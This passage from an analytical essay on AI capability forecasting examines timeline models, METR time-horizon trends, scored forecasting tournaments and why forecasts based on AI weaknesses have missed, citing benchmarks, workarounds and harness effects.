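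The AI Futures Project dropped its list of gaps at the end of 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone it calls the "automated coder" and considers slightly easier than the superhuman coder. The model extends METR's time horizon until it is long enough for that milestone. This single threshold stands in for all the gaps, although Lifland had earlier preferred to list them separately.

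The new model put the superhuman coder in 2032, where the old ones had said 2027 or 2028. Most of the change came from corrections to the modelling and little from new evidence. In the group's main comparison, a five-year delay broke down roughly as follows:

- two years from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated
- one year from slower growth in computing power and staff
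- one year from counting the computing power that experiments use up
- one year from revised estimates of time horizons and similar quantities.

A few months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. New models had kept up the faster trend, so both forecasters shortened their doubling times from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At four months a doubling, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

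Such a model is very sensitive to some of its assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 adjustable numbers in the AI Futures Model. Changing one of them, which sets how quickly later doublings get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has eight such numbers and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development around 2032.

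Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project gave most weight to a third approach, which tracks *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate, and it needs neither a list of gaps nor a required time horizon. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

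Uplift is closer than any benchmark to what is being forecast, so a forecast based on it is less likely to miss an unlisted gap. But uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that it had reached 4, while METR found between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study and said these figures were probably too low. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months. Uplift, time horizons and company revenue all led to similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring, but the same person chose the main numbers in all three calculations, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

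### When the pace itself changes

All of these methods depend on a rate of progress measured in the past. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reported that this rate had roughly doubled at Anthropic. The report drew on internal data and interviews, and its main public measure was Anthropic's version of a general index that combines many benchmark scores. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) quotes the report as finding that the index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

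METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and attributed most of the present speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR found such reports hard to interpret. Anthropic cut from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the part of the case that convinced METR.

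If the finding is right, dates based on older rates are too late. The 27 months in the illustration above would shrink to about 14 at 1.9 times the old pace, or to between 10 and 18 across the interval. A trend line fitted to several years of scores would reflect the faster pace only gradually, because it averages the slow period with the fast one. Applying this adjustment to the AI Futures Project's models would count the same effect twice, because they already include a speed-up from AI research.

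The faster pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent growth to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Epoch AI found that several upward-bending curves fit the recent scores well, so the data show an acceleration but don't determine its size.

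The speed-up may not reach every ability. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports much slower growth on real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time inside the company grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart implied. A forecaster could reasonably halve the expected duration of a gap in planning puzzles or in causal questions with definite answers. There is much less reason to do so for open-ended projects, and the closing date for a calibration gap depends more on whether a developer changes what it rewards in training.

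## How have forecasts from weaknesses turned out, and why do they miss?

Enough predictions about AI can now be checked to assess how well forecasts from weaknesses work. Some are well-known claims that AI lacks a particular ability. These name a weakness, but nobody has collected them systematically. The rest come from tournaments in which people assign probabilities to future test results. Researchers can score these forecasts properly, but organizers seldom ask forecasters what weakness they had in mind.

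### Eight dated claims

Yann LeCun based several predictions on his view that AI needs a world model. In the 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he argued that babies learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and that this background lets a teenager learn to drive in about 20 hours. He said a system without it would have to run off a cliff thousands of times before learning to avoid one. His best-known example from that year is that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it. In a 2024 interview, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he said AI still could not learn to clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old learns in one go.

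The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2019 to be easy for people and hard for systems that rely on patterns from training. Models took until December 2024 to reach the target score of 85%, as the forum post *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026) points out.

The table lists eight claims that name an ability or a pace of progress and that later evidence can at least partly settle. Several are famous, and claims often become famous because they failed, so the table can't show how often such forecasts fail in general. Three of the claims come from AISI's October 2025 list: one barrier that has since been overcome, one that remains and one extrapolation.

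| Date | Who | Claim | Position in late 2026 | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | François Chollet | Systems that rely on learned patterns will struggle with simple, unfamiliar puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | A model reached the 85% target in December 2024 | 5 years |
| 2022 | Yann LeCun | Text can't teach a model that an object moves with its table | GPT-4 answered such questions in 2023 | About 1 year |
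| 2022–2023 | Subbarao Kambhampati | Language models can't plan on their own | The best model rivals planning programs on fully described problems | About 3 years |
| 2024 | Yann LeCun | AI can't learn household chores as a child does | Robots still struggle with soft objects and long chores | Still holds |
| April 2025 | AI Futures Project | AI automates coding in early 2027 and surpasses people at everything within about a year (*AI 2027*) | Progress is somewhat slower than in the scenario | Not yet due |
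| October 2025 | AISI | Lack of original insight could be a significant barrier | AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 | 11 months |
| October 2025 | AISI | AI lags on work that is hard to check | METR still found a lag in November 2026 | Still holds |
| October 2025 | AISI | On the current trend, models will manage month-long tasks by 2030 | The trend now points to 2027 | Not yet due |

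AI overcame the barrier of original insight fastest. Most of the experts AISI interviewed saw the lack of scientifically valuable insights as a major shortcoming, and AISI noted that agents built to write scientific papers mostly recycled existing ideas. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. The problem concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. It is therefore unclear how much of the insight was the model's own, but AI can clearly now produce results of that value.

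The claims that failed all concerned tasks with checkable answers, such as puzzles, plans or proofs. The two that still hold concern physical skill and judgement. Eight hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but we would expect this split if AI improves fastest where a program can check the result.

AISI's date for month-long tasks now looks too late because it assumed METR's old doubling time of seven months, and time horizons have since grown faster. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and a working month of 167 hours is 6.2 doublings longer. At seven months per doubling, models would reach that length in early 2029. But *METR Time Horizons* reported in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At METR's latest pace, models would reach a working month in the second half of 2027.

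*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and estimated that real progress had run at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, depending on the measures included. The section on coding in early 2026 matched events well, but China had not merged its AI projects as predicted. Data from inside AI companies suggest a much larger error. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. A hundredfold gap is nearly seven doublings, which would take about two years at METR's latest pace and longer at the slower pace Naam finds on real work.

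The date in a scenario can also be out of step with its authors' views by the time it is published. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland says the scenario's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing in 2024. Kokotajlo had moved his median later by the time they published, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

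### Forecasts that someone has scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By 2025 the answers to 38 of their 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results of four AI tests.

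| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. One wave of general progress raised all four results, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated surprises would be. The forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen, expecting it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 when it cost $7.50, so their error on AI wasn't simply scepticism about technology.

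Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule that the trend would continue. Anyone who adjusts a trend because of a weakness they noticed should therefore have good evidence for the adjustment.

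Other contests found similar errors. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran one on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), actual scores on tests such as MATH were at the far upper end of what forecasters thought possible. Machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. An earlier review by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that AI forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. Most of those forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the reviewer saw no clear pattern in the biggest misses.

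More recent forecasts have had the same problem. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it polls regularly. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This result is less dramatic than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them.

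In spring 2026 the panel's median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert gave a 50% chance that models would reach eight hours by 2030. A model's 80% horizon is usually about 0.2 times its 50% horizon. If that holds for the newest models, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies about 5.4 hours at 80%, and one more doubling or less would reach eight hours, though METR measured the newest models on different tasks.

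These scores measure how well people predicted when something would happen, not whether they were right about the underlying weakness. The closest thing to a scored forecast based on a weakness is the panel's survey from August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. One event with a 10% chance can't show that a forecast was bad, but the sceptics' written reasons show which weaknesses they were relying on. They said that such problems needed conceptual breakthroughs beyond current AI, or entirely new architectures. Several pointed out that models solved fewer than 10% of the hardest problems on the benchmark FrontierMath. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025, 15 months before OpenAI published its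 solution, that AI was very far from saying anything serious about those problems.

Some sceptics reasoned that the question might not officially count as answered by 2027, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. A forecaster could therefore get the official answer right while being wrong about what AI can do.

LEAP also asked what share of the panel's experts would still call certain AI limitations serious at the end of 2030. The median forecasts were 55% for metacognition, 50% for generalisation and for robotics, 35% for invented facts, 30% for shallow reasoning and 20% for long-term memory. These forecasts are directly about gaps, but they will be scored against expert opinion, and not for four years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. If those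 also asked forecasters to name the weakness behind each prediction, researchers could score the diagnosis and the date separately.

### Developers train on what people measure

A published weakness gives developers something to work on. OpenAI trained an early version of o3, which reached the ARC-AGI-1 target, partly on the test's public practice puzzles. The rules allowed this, but it means that the test itself helped to close the gap. One commenter on *Current Limitations of LLMs* argues that any test forecasters rely on attracts such effort and then stops indicating wider ability, pointing out that models struggled again with each new version of ARC-AGI. The post's author disagreed, saying that a 12-year-old could still beat models at the puzzles after years of effort by developers. The author added that if a year of attention could fix any weakness, that would itself be important, because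 a capable enough AI could then fix the rest.

At the time of that exchange, in July 2026, the best OpenAI model scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra had nearly perfect scores within months, so a year of attention was more than enough in this case. But in November it still judged distances in real scenes badly, so its ARC-AGI scores were a poor guide to how it would do on any job that involves measuring from images.

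AI has also improved at mathematics faster than people expected. When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, mathematicians called its problems "our best guesses for challenges that would stump AI". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months. Epoch AI cautions that progress may be slower on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

### Reaching the result by another route

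Hendrycks and colleagues use the term *capability contortions* for developers' use of a model's strengths to make up for its weaknesses. Their main example is memory. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, but users could paste an entire codebase into its *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which let the model work with information it had never learned.

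This workaround has done better than one would expect from the zero score. Since GPT-5 came out, the longest time horizon has grown from about two hours to 27 hours, although models' weights still don't change while people use them. A forecaster who concluded in 2025 that a model without lasting memory couldn't do a day's work would have been wrong by late 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues expected long contexts to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. METR's 27-hour tasks don't quite test this, because an agent finishes them faster than a person and may never have to keep track of several days' work.

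The workaround has its own weaknesses. *Current Limitations of LLMs* reports that models recall facts less accurately from very long contexts, and that condensing the context can drop important details. A condensed history can also preserve an early assumption that the model then struggles to revise, even when it meets contrary evidence. These faults would do the most damage in jobs that last for weeks. Anthropic's shop agent, which went back to offering discounts, illustrates this kind of failure.

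A workaround can also cost too much to be practical. *Current Limitations of LLMs* gives the example of video, which a model can in principle process as a series of still images. An hour of video at 60 frames a second has 216,000 frames. At about 2,000 tokens a frame and $5 per million tokens, processing it would take 432 million tokens and cost $2,160. Until the price falls, almost no customer would use a model to watch long videos this way, so a forecast that models can't do it would be wrong in principle but right in practice.

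The weaknesses LeCun described were partly real, but developers found ways around them. No machine learns to drive in 20 hours, yet a panellist in LEAP's survey cited Waymo's driverless cars as evidence that getting around in the physical world is manageable. LeCun was right that machines learn slowly, but companies may be able to make up for this by giving them far more practice than a person gets.

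The table example failed for a similar reason. Perhaps no text states that an object moves with its table, but a lot of writing about trays, trucks and trains implies it. LeCun's broader argument rests on the amount of information in what we see. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, around 50 times as much as a person could read in 170,000 years. That comparison doesn't show which facts are missing from text. But models' poor results on IntPhys 2 showed that they lacked a general understanding of physics, even though they could answer his question about the table.

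Whether a forecast was right depends partly on whether a workaround counts as closing the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues call memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI, while LEAP's experts thought it the limitation least likely to count as serious in 2030. Many of the optimists expected databases and note-keeping agents to be enough. Both views could turn out to be right, since a model with these workarounds could still be unable to learn on the job, even if most users no longer notice.

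### Help from the harness

Sometimes the software or instructions around a model supply what it seems to lack. Language models used to be bad at adding large numbers, and they did not improve gradually as they got bigger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a sharp jump once people prompted them to work step by step. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted a lasting gap, but a change to the instructions closed it. The report says researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are, even though overall performance improves steadily. Forecasting one ability is therefore riskier than forecasting AI in general.

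OpenAI's change to the ARC-AGI-3 harness, which roughly tripled its model's score, is a later case of the same kind. Harnesses can also add checks. If a model makes a mistake in 10% of answers, and a second pass catches 90% of the mistakes, only 1% of answers are still wrong:

0.10 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.01

*Current Limitations of LLMs* gives this example to explain why progress has been so fast where answers are easy to verify, but warns that the approach doesn't always work. The calculation assumes that the second pass is as likely to catch one mistake as another. However, two models in the causal experiments described earlier made the same error, and a model that shares an error would miss it when checking.

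Search tools similarly reduce invented facts without improving a model's memory, because a model that looks up a birthday doesn't have to remember it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that search hides two weaknesses. The model still can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no growing record of its dealings with a user. Web search compensates for the first but does little for the second. A company that sees few invented facts when it tests an assistant on public questions could therefore be surprised when the assistant forgets what a customer asked for last week.

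A harness can also make a forecaster too optimistic. Anyone who judged GPT-6 Astra's skill with real robots by simulations that allowed many retries would have overestimated it.

### Tests that measure something else

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well AI predicts real events, shows that a benchmark gap can close while the real task remains undone. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Its statistical tests found no significant difference between the best AI systems and the superforecasters, and the institute said the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

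Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Forecasters are given that price, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* found that several models copied it. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. Copying earns a decent score because markets are fairly accurate. Good Judgment sells the work of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but an independent analysis, Dominus's *The copier line* (2026), supports it. Dominus checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Among those with enough market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons.

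The median superforecaster didn't beat the price either. So on the market questions, parity between AI and superforecasters means that both came close to a price they already had. A company that wants forecasts on questions without a market, such as whether a supplier will deliver on time, learns little from this. Metaculus ran a cleaner test in spring 2026 by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the competing bots. *FutureEval spring results* reports that the professionals still did better.

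Tests can also understate ability. The largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles in Apple's tests required answers longer than the models could write, so failing them did not necessarily show poor reasoning. A test can also become too easy to measure progress. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Once models can do nearly all of them, their scores give little indication of how much longer a task they could complete.

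Hendrycks and colleagues expect automatic tests to cover their subject inadequately, so they treat a good score on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for mastering the task. They suggest rewording the questions, or using similar new ones, to see whether the score holds. That would have helped with the car wash question and the causal benchmark where models could find a shortcut, but not with ForecastBench, because a model can copy the price however the question is worded.

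### Weaknesses missing from the list

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, published a list of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong. In one, two trophies were on a table and another was added, and GPT-2 gave a total of five. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, a larger model then solved most of the problems on this and similar lists. Critics found slightly harder problems that it still failed and argued that these were the ones that required real intelligence, and the cycle repeated.

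The post treats this as evidence that bigger models will fix such errors, and for individual problems that prediction has usually been right. But the critics were also right each time that more weaknesses remained. A list of known gaps tends to make people underestimate both the chance that those gaps will be fixed and the number of weaknesses that will remain afterwards.

*AI 2027* is an example of the optimistic error. According to Lifland in the AXRP interview, Kokotajlo thought in 2024 that AI was already very good at most things except working through long series of steps, and that developers mainly needed to train it for that. Time horizons then grew quickly, but agents inside AI companies still fail on much shorter tasks than METR's results would suggest. Some of the causes are vague requests, unfamiliar codebases and work that no program can grade. The forecast's appendix included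 several of these and allotted a few months to each. In 2026, Lifland was glad he had allowed extra time for unknown problems, because his later date for the superhuman coder now seemed more accurate to him than the model's.

People who ignored models' weaknesses made larger errors than those who based forecasts on them. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus recalls that some people seriously expected language models to lead to AGI by 2025. They extrapolated from what models did well, and the weaknesses mattered more than they thought.

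Whether a list of weaknesses could ever be complete depends on how many separate abilities there are. The commenter on *Current Limitations of LLMs* who distrusted popular tests compares AI's skills to small islands in an ocean of tasks that people can do, and notes that no job has yet been fully automated by a language model. On this view, closing one gap is little evidence that the next will close. The post's author thinks there are only a few dozen categories. Models learned to write poetry, use a desktop computer and solve old mathematical problems without much explicit training for each, which would be surprising if every skill were separate. GPT-6 Astra's success on new kinds of puzzle supports the author's view, while the uneven results in OpenAI's internal data, where success depended heavily on the kind of work, support the commenter's. AISI seems to have allowed for both possibilities,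 since it warned that unforeseen bottlenecks might emerge.

### Right about the present

A forecast based on a gap in AI capabilities can be right about how to use AI now even if it is wrong about how long the gap will last. For example, the ARC-AGI-3 scores of March 2026 were a good reason not to have an agent use unfamiliar software without instructions, regardless of how GPT-6 Astra performed later. A manager assigning tasks to an agent this month needs to know what this month's models can do, and can test again when a new one comes out.

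The data from inside AI companies support this defence, since Naam found that agents were reliable for minutes of real work where benchmarks suggested hours. AISI's list from a year earlier included unreliability, messy environments and work that is hard to check. That list would have been a better guide to how much supervision agents needed than the benchmark estimates.

The length of task a model can handle also depends on the reliability required. *Current Limitations of LLMs* gives Mythos a horizon of about 17 hours at 50% success but only four minutes at 99%. The shorter horizon is the relevant one for a hospital that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred. The post also notes that people can still talk commercial chatbots into unreasonable discounts. Companies therefore either limit the chatbots to scripted tasks or have a person review their decisions, which takes away much of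 the saving in time and money.

Even a claim about current capabilities needs to specify the model and the harness, as the differences between models on 3D scenes showed. Claims about checkable work have recently gone out of date within months, so a company should retest them with every major release. Weaknesses in physical work and judgement have lasted longer, so ADeLe-style predictions about them would go out of date more slowly.

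The defence doesn't extend to decisions that are hard to reverse. A school that redesigns a four-year course around what AI can't do, or a government that writes a law around it, needs the gap to last as well as exist. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that organisations keep relying on forecasts that underestimate near-term progress, and that institutions which expect gradual change lose time to prepare. In mathematics, experts in 2025 gave AI a 20% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. An institution relying on that forecast would have planned for at least five more years before it happened, but would have had only one.
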